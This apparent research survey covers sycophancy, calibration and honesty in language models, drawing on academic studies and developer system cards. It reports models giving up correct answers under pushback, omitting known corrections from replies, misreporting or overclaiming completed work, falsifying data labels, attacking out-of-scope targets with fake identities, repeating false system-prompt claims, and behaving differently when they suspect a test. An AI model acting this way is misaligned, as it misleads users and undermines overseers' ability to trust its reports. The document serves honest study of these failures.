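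In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguished how strongly a model favors an answer from how much a user's claim shifts it. They tested 13 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from five families of small open models, mostly from around 2024. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets covering academic subjects, school science, common misconceptions, and factual questions from earlier research on sycophancy.

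The researchers showed the model each question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability it gave to each option. The lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one. The push is how much the sentence reduces this lead. If the suggested option becomes the most probable, the remaining lead is zero or negative, so the push is at least as large as the original lead. A push that large doesn't always make the suggested option the most probable, because a third option can be more probable than both.

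In an invented example, two models date the lighthouse's electric light to 1947, and a user suggests 1931. The suggestion raises each model's natural log-odds for 1931 by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20.

| | Probability of 1947 | Probability of 1931 | Lead before | Lead after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 10% | 2.08 | −0.92 | Flips to 1931 |
| Model B | 96% | 1% | 4.56 | 1.56 | Stays at 1947 |

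Counting only changed answers would make model B look more resistant, although the user influenced both models equally. Model B's larger lead would also make it keep a wrong answer when the user correctly objected.

Post-training (all training after the base model) multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty. Accuracy rose by up to 17 percentage points on the misconceptions but by only a few points elsewhere. The released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when the claim came with the question, even though the claim pushed them at least as much.

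Within each model, the push from a given sentence varied much less than the lead did. A rational reader would treat testimony in roughly this way, since under Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by the same factor however firmly the reader held the answer. But some of the push doesn't come from testimony. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer was B.

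### Deference before post-training, capitulation after it

All the base models already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave some sources more weight than others. Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, and checked whether each base model and its released version ranked the two in the same order. They did in 196 of 200 cases across the four datasets, though post-training often made the differences larger.

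Newer models also defer to users. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, to judge moral conflicts, debate questions and pairs of answers. They divided how often a model takes a position when the user leans towards it by how often it does so when the user leans away, then took the base-10 logarithm as the score. A model that says yes 60% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second scores 0.30. On pairs of answers, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.25 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35. Scores generally rose with the user's stated certainty. These questions have no agreed answer, so the scores measure the user's influence on the model rather than the model's errors.

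Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when the user spoke after the model had answered. They first sent an objection that gave no reason or alternative, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their right answers, and almost never changed them on the fifth of questions where those answers had the largest lead. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up right answers more often than its base model at every level of certainty. On the fifth where they were most certain, the released models still abandoned between 6% and 52% of their right answers.

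The researchers then sent "I think the answer is B" as the reply, with B a wrong option. The post-trained models followed this suggestion on 61% to 100% of the questions they knew, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

Firmness often made little difference to whether a model kept its answer after disagreement. Five of the nine post-trained checkpoints (all three from OLMo-2, and the released Llama-3.1 and Mistral models) gave up all or nearly all of even their firmest answers. The three Tülu-3 checkpoints gave up between a third and three quarters of theirs. The released Qwen2.5 model gave up about a quarter of its firmest answers and nearly all of its least firm, so post-training can produce a model whose certainty affects how it responds to disagreement.

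The comparison with base models has some weaknesses. The researchers left out the OLMo-2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter after the user's reply. The other base models might keep an answer partly because they tend to repeat text. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama-3.1 base model changed its answer on about half the questions when the user named an alternative. On one dataset, where each question had only two options, the base models did change their answers when the user objected without naming an alternative.

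Models already gave in to users' objections after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In the Tülu-3 family, this tendency was strongest at that stage and fell with preference training, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most of the sycophancy in small open models predates preference training.

### Longer arguments with newer models

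Yao's conversations ended after one objection, and the models replied with a single letter. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) let arguments run for up to 25 turns and included four commercial models from 2026. Another language model played a user convinced of something false. This simulated user read each reply, chose from 24 tactics, and never conceded. The conversation ended early if the model under test asserted the false belief in its own voice as a general truth, which Tang and colleagues call a collapse.

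Half of the 200 conversations started with a question containing a false factual assumption, and the other half with a request for advice based on a stereotype. The table shows the share that had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns.

| Model | False fact, 5 turns | 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
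| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model failed to state the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which could have affected its own score. A person who checked 100 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 88.

These tests applied unusually persistent pressure, and few real users would argue for 25 turns. The user's tactics also mattered. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the false facts within five turns of adaptive pressure, but on only 20% when the user followed a fixed script. Across the models, emotional appeals weakened the correct position on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 22% for plain disagreement.

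Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. In most of the collapses Tang and colleagues could examine, the correct fact still appeared in that reasoning. The share was 83% for both Gemini and DeepSeek on false facts, and 50% for Claude. In one conversation about whether traffic lights use weight sensors, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct the claim, but the reply omitted the correction. Written reasoning may not show everything that leads to an answer, but missing knowledge is unlikely to explain these collapses.

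Models are sometimes less sycophantic under repeated pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that sycophancy in Grok-4.2-Reasoning's written reasoning fell from 37% under a single message to 11% under repeated pressure. For Mistral-Small-4, it fell only from 61% to 57%.

### Would calibration training help?

If most of Yao's post-trained models give up firm answers almost as readily as loose ones, a more accurate estimate of confidence might not change how they respond to objections. But Yao and colleagues measured firmness, which can be high on wrong answers, and none of their checkpoints had gone through calibration training. A model that has learned to report its confidence might also use that estimate when deciding how to answer an objection.

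No published experiment appears to have trained a model with a reward for calibration or abstention and then measured how often it gives up right answers under pushback. Sahoo ran the reverse experiment, rewarding agreement, and calibration barely changed. This is weak evidence that calibration and the tendency to give in to pushback can change separately.

In the closest experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B trivia questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers (*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*). After the persuasion, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.26 when confidence was measured from the probabilities of the words in the model's answers, and from 0.22 to 0.42 when the model stated its confidence. The model switched from right to wrong answers far more often than from wrong to right.

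Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations, using conversations that included persuasion. Its ECE was 0.05 before the persuasion and 0.02 after. They did not change the language model, so it gave in as often as before. A confidence estimate can therefore be well calibrated after every turn even though the model still abandons correct answers. For example, a model that answered "1931, but I'm only 20% sure" after an objection would be honest about its confidence in the new answer but would still have dropped the correct one.

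To keep the model from giving in to objections, Zhang and colleagues had to use the confidence estimate when choosing words. Each candidate word gets the score λp + (1 − λ)c, where p is the model's probability for the word and c is the estimated confidence. From the second turn on, the method also brings back candidates from the first answer. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the user has argued for 1931. If 1931 has a probability of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.2, it scores 0.45. If 1947 has a probability of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.8, it scores 0.55, so the method chooses 1947. Zhang and colleagues report that this made answers more accurate under persuasion.

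Calibration results also depend on how confidence is measured. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four confidence measures through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. As the user kept talking, the model's stated confidence fell, even when accuracy was flat or rising, while the average probability it assigned to its words often rose. After a single user message, calibration error had fallen on one of these two measures, risen on the other and stayed about the same on a third. A calibration score from the second turn could therefore improve just because the model had become less confident about everything.

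Tran's results also show why a model should not always hold firm. Tran collected 81 answers that stayed wrong when the model was asked to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them, and a new chat corrected none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. A bare objection made right answers unstable without correcting the wrong ones. Training a model never to change its answer would prevent the harm from bad suggestions, but it would also keep the model from benefiting from good ones.

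A model under pressure can also abstain. When Tran gave the model that option, it abstained on 94% of the persistent errors but also on 62% of the right answers it had kept. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested agents that answer from retrieved documents. When the documents didn't settle the question, a user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41 percentage points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen3.5, but hardly changed it in Gemma. The insisting message also asked the model to confirm the claim, which may account for some of the rise. A model trained to say "I don't know" might say it to avoid disagreeing with the user, and so give up an answer it had good reason to keep.

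A direct test would train separate copies of one model with the correctness-only reward, the added Brier term, and an abstention reward. Each copy would answer questions with known answers and state its confidence. The user would then object without giving a reason, suggest a wrong answer, or suggest the right one. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays the same first answer in every condition and includes a control without the line of pressure. If 5% of right answers changed in the control and 30% changed after an objection, pressure would account for 25 of the 30 percentage points.

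The researchers would compare the copies on answers with the same chance of being right, and count abstentions separately from switches. Calibration training would have helped if its copy kept more of its well-founded answers than the correctness-only copy while still accepting good corrections. If both copies dropped well-founded answers equally often, the training would have improved only the stated confidence. Adding copies also trained on raters' preferences would show whether any benefit survives that training.

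### What later fine-tuning damages

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own field, such as medicine or law. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a model's willingness to admit ignorance. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, it became much more likely to invent answers to questions it should decline, such as ones with a false premise.

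The team found two signs that the model could still recognise these questions. Much of its honesty came back after only 60 updates on examples of saying "I don't know". Also, probes trained on the original model's internal activations to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones still worked well on the fine-tuned model without retraining. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the expression of uncertainty but left the underlying awareness largely intact.

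The evidence fits this conclusion but doesn't fully establish it. The probe might detect features of the questions, such as an invented name or an odd premise, rather than what the model knows. Fast recovery might just mean that "I don't know" is an easy phrase to learn. Both results would be stronger evidence if they held on questions that look ordinary and differ only in whether the model knows the answer.

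The repair, called Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, returns some of the model's neurons to their values before fine-tuning. It first estimates how much each neuron matters for honesty (h) and for the new task (t), using the average squared gradient on 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples. It then ranks the neurons by h × ln(h/t). A neuron with h = 4 and t = 1 scores 5.5. One with h = 4 and t = 4 scores 0 because it matters just as much for the task, so resetting it would probably harm task performance.

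The method resets the top half of the neurons in each layer, but only in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed those neurons most. This affects a fifth of the parameters. The restored neurons no longer fit well with the ones that stayed fine-tuned, so a final step adjusts the restored neurons to bring the model's activations on honesty questions closer to the original model's.

The table compares the repair with other methods after fine-tuning on HotpotQA. Scores are averages over five honesty tests. F1 measures how closely the model's refusals match the set of unanswerable questions. The refusal gap is the model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus its rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

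| Repair | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 31.1 | 30.7% |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples | 0.71 | 33.4 | 27.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.71 | 37.4 | 29.0% |
| Restoring neurons | 0.73 | 42.6 | 30.3% |

Restoring neurons gave the best balance and kept nearly all the accuracy on the new task. It took about four minutes, compared with nearly nine for the next fastest method tested. Results were similar after fine-tuning on medical exam questions, with an average F1 of 0.73 and a refusal gap of 46.2.

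The refusal gap is more informative than F1, because a model that refuses everything can still get a respectable F1. One method in the comparison had an F1 of 0.67 on the false-premise questions but a gap of only 2.3 points, so it barely distinguished the two kinds of question. On those same questions, restoring neurons made the model decline more often but not more selectively, raising F1 from 0.57 to 0.68 while narrowing the gap from 23.3 to 17.6 points.

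Shi and colleagues say their method recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty. Their main comparison leaves out the original model's scores, so readers can't use it to check how much of the loss remains. The method also needs the original weights and restores only honesty the model had before fine-tuning.

The study measured refusals, and it did not start from a model trained with a calibration reward. Such a model may be similarly fragile, though. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found signs that calibration training mainly changes how a model turns an existing internal signal into a stated number. Later fine-tuning could disrupt that conversion without changing the signal, in which case a short round of retraining might restore it.

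The type of later training probably also matters. In experiments with Qwen3-4B, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that imitating correct answers left the model's confidence well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation made it overconfident. This is consistent with Shi's result, because a model can have well-calibrated confidence in its answers and still answer questions it should decline. The finding suggests that a developer who trains for calibration first and for raters' approval afterwards could lose some of the benefit.

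Confidence estimates can also become outdated when a model learns new facts. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested confidence estimators on successive checkpoints from the first round of training. They separately examined questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong. An estimator that gives low confidence to every question about obscure lighthouses can look well calibrated on average, but its confidence won't rise when the model learns the answer to one of them.

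Estimators trained on earlier checkpoints did worse on these questions than ones trained on the later checkpoints, even when both did about equally well on the full set. Training one estimator on several checkpoints at once helped. A developer who keeps updating a model may need to recheck its calibration after each update, particularly on questions whose answers have changed.

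## What do developers report about honesty in their current models?

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models, and the researchers knew what training they had given each one. Commercial developers publish many test results for models that people use every day, but few details of how they trained those models. The results appear mainly in system cards, the long reports that developers release with a new model.

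Two system cards from September 2026 cover honesty in some detail: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Anthropic has since released newer models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later and upgraded Fable and Mythos in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

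### What the developers say they train for

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same in Claude's constitution. To teach Astra the Model Spec, OpenAI had it work through many examples of how the principles apply in real situations. Anthropic says its post-training aims for behaviour that matches the values in the constitution.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, calls honesty a core training objective for that model. According to the summary, the card defines honesty as asserting only what the model believes, expressing appropriate uncertainty instead of guessing, and avoiding false impressions. This definition includes both calibration and honesty in the narrower sense, so a model could improve on one part and get worse on another.

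OpenAI says it pays special attention to deception because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and because deception may be a sign that the model puts finishing a task ahead of safety.

A developer that says it wants calibrated answers could train for them in different ways. It could add a Brier penalty based on an answer key, or ask raters to favour well-placed hedges, which would make the training depend on the raters' own tastes again. Anthropic pays crowd workers to help improve its models, partly by choosing between answers. Rater approval can therefore still influence the training, but Anthropic doesn't say how much weight those choices carry.

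### Counting errors and abstentions separately

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions across 41 topics without web search. Each reply counts as right, wrong or an abstention. The main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This is the penalty rule with λ = 1, rather than the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

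The table shows how much the choice of score matters, using results for three hypothetical models on 100 questions. The last column gives each model's wrong answers as a share of its wrong answers and abstentions combined.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong | Score with λ = 3 | Wrong instead of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 18 | 7 | 57 | 21 | 72% |
| B | 66 | 8 | 26 | 58 | 42 | 24% |
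| C | 30 | 5 | 65 | 25 | 15 | 7% |

Model A ranks first if only right answers count. Model B leads narrowly if each wrong answer loses a point, and by a wide margin if it loses three. Model C is the best at identifying questions it can't answer correctly, but most questions fall into that group.

*Behold Mythos!* reports a similar split in a real model's rankings. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and for the index that balances right answers against invented ones, but only 15th for "non-hallucination rate", which corresponds to the last column of the table. It scored high on the index because it knew a lot, but when it didn't know an answer, it was more likely to guess than 14 other models.

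Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 when Anthropic ran the benchmark's public questions. That could mean 57% right and none wrong, 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong, or anything in between. When the benchmark launched in 2025, few leading models scored above zero. However, public questions can end up in training data, which would raise a model's score without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know.

The model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave roughly one extra wrong answer for every extra right one. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. This trade is neutral if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds (λ = 1), but if it subtracts three times as much (λ = 3), the more cautious Mythos 5 would score higher. A developer who picks models by their net score has no reason to prefer the cautious one, even for medical questions.

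### Errors that users noticed

OpenAI tested its new model, Astra, for factual errors on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing a mistake. It checked whether each reply contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest when the models had little time to reason.

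Real conversations reflect what users ask better than trivia questions do, but a test built from conversations that users flagged can include only the mistakes they noticed. It misses confident false answers that convinced their readers, which are the kind of error that pressure to win approval should encourage. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that are prone to errors.

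Counting replies with any error also favours models that write shorter replies. If each factual statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a reply with 20 statements has a 33% chance of containing an error, and a reply with 11 has a 20% chance. Shorter replies might help explain why GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, also made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its answers were about 45% shorter on HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations. Length is a less likely explanation for Astra, whose answers on HealthBench were about as long as its predecessor's.

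Neither of OpenAI's two measures distinguishes a correct answer from an abstention, because a reply of "I don't know" contains no factual error. The improvement could come from better knowledge, more abstention, or both.

### False reports of finished work

OpenAI tested two ways an agent can mislead a user about its own work. In one test, models did coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke dishonesty. A model failed if its final message misrepresented what it had done, for example by claiming to have checked something it hadn't. In the other test, models got tasks that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. A model failed if its final message didn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable.

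OpenAI compares each new model with an older one at maximum reasoning effort. The table shows how many times higher the older model's failure rate was.

| New model | Older model | Misreported coding work | Didn't mention the broken search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 times | 10 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | nearly 8 times | nearly 16 times |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | more than 3 times | nearly 3 times |

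These are large improvements. The figures for GPT-6 Sol and Luna come from slightly updated versions of the tests, so they aren't strictly comparable with Astra's. Still, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol improved at least as much as the flagship, which suggests that more capable models aren't automatically more candid about their work.

Users can't work out from a ratio how often to expect a false report, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% are both fourfold. OpenAI also ran these tests without the standard instructions its products include to prevent such deception. That is a sensible way to test the model itself, but the instructions may matter a lot in practice, as the wording of the prompt did in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*.

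To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each write a new ending, and ran an automated monitor over the results. The share of tasks with a low-severity flag was 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.62% for Astra. Typical low-severity problems include overstating confidence and overclaiming success, and the categories that declined included deception and "concealed uncertainty". Astra still drew a flag on about one task in seven, although some of the monitor's 11 categories have little to do with honesty.

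The decline in concealed uncertainty is hard to interpret because OpenAI judged these cases from the model's written reasoning, and it also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. A monitor can detect concealed uncertainty mainly when the reasoning expresses doubt that the reply leaves out, such as when the reasoning includes "1931 is a guess" and the reply gives only "1931". If the reasoning never mentions the guess, the reply is just as misleading but harder to flag.

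### Owning up

Anthropic tests for similar problems with an automated audit in which two AI models act as investigators. Each investigator explores about 2,100 written scenarios once, usually through many separate conversations, so each model under test goes through about 4,100 investigations. The audit scores the tested model's behaviour out of 10.

In this audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task, and much less likely to misstate the contents of files or of a user's earlier messages. But it was broadly similar to other recent models on a separate measure of failing to disclose bad or lazy work.

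Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested a near-final version of Astra, found a similar gap. OpenAI reports that in one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. Li and colleagues trained a model to admit its faults when asked, and Apollo's result suggests that a model can still fail to do this even when it commits far fewer faults.

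The UK AI Security Institute found deception aimed at people other than the user. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation, and OpenAI reports that the model sometimes attacked targets outside the task's scope, including by creating fake identities to deceive open-source developers. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it is unclear whether it would treat real developers the same way.

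### Agreement, warmth and requested falsehoods

In its audit, Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Including contrition is useful because apologising for a correct answer is another way of telling users what they want to hear. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models. It was also less warm than Mythos 5 and more of a "wet blanket", Anthropic's term for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone.

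In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy and hallucination, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. This fits with Ibrahim and colleagues' results on training for warmth. If raters prefer the warmer model, later training on their choices could bring back some of the sycophancy along with the warmth.

*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 pushed back 77.2% of the time when a user's question rested on a false premise, and that an early Mythos model did so 80% of the time. Opus 4.7 therefore let nearly a quarter of false premises pass, even though its headline honesty rate, from a different test, was 92%.

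Mythos 5.1 did worse than its recent predecessors on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. MASK records a model's belief without pressure, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure from a user or system prompt. Anthropic used 904 prompts and traced the decline to system prompts containing instructions to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. The model identified the claims as false in its written reasoning, but went along with them because it judged them "low-harm".

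This can mislead users, because system prompts usually come from the company that deploys the model, and the person reading the reply may never see them. A user who asked that assistant about the moon landing would get a false answer, even though the model could give the correct one. If someone asks for a conspiracy theory and gets one, nobody is misled, so that case is arguably closer to writing fiction than to lying. The audit measures mostly unprompted sycophancy and deception, so its results could improve while honesty under such system prompts got worse.

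### Models as graders, and models that suspect a test

Anthropic's audit uses AI investigators so it can run thousands of investigations, but the AI judges may share the faults of the models they test. Anthropic checked for one such fault by having Claude grade transcripts of bad behaviour, telling it in some cases that another copy of Claude had written them and in others that a different company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards supposed copies of Claude by 0.1 points out of 10, a difference too small to explain much. The check didn't test whether graders prefer confident answers regardless of who wrote them, which is the larger worry.

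Expert teams noticed a different weakness in Mythos 5.2 when they worked with it on scientific problems. Anthropic's conclusion, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", and that it overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. Judgements of novelty have no answer key, so the training methods that reward calibration on trivia can't be applied directly to them. Gains on AA-Omniscience may be weak evidence of improvement in judgements like these.

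A model that suspects a test may also behave better than it would with a real user. Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The rate of such mentions was much lower in OpenAI's Codex simulation, at 9.6%. Even excluding cases where either model mentioned a possible evaluation, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, though these flags mostly concern unauthorised actions rather than honesty.

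Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### Which change deserves the credit?

Even if all the improvements are real, they don't show that honesty training caused them, because developers change many things between one model and the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to changes that range from the mix of pre-training data to how answers are graded during reinforcement learning.

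A model can also make fewer errors just because it has more knowledge. If a model that always answers improves from 60% to 80% accuracy, its error rate halves, even though it still never abstains when unsure. Mythos 5.1 may be a partial example, since it gave more right answers than Mythos 5 and abstained less.

Access to tools has a similar effect. According to figures from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card, cited in the press article on Opus 4.7, up to 10.9% of responses contained incorrect information without web browsing and 5.8% with it. Browsing roughly halved the error rate without retraining the model.

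The browsing figures are informative because only one thing changed. An equivalent test of honesty training would be an ablation, which compares the model with a copy trained the same way but without the honesty component. Developers seldom publish ablations, perhaps because training a second copy of a frontier model is expensive. A cheaper version would branch off two copies shortly before the honesty training begins and reward only one of them for candour. Giving both the same tests of abstention, false reports and pushback would show how much the reward contributed, at least at that stage of training.
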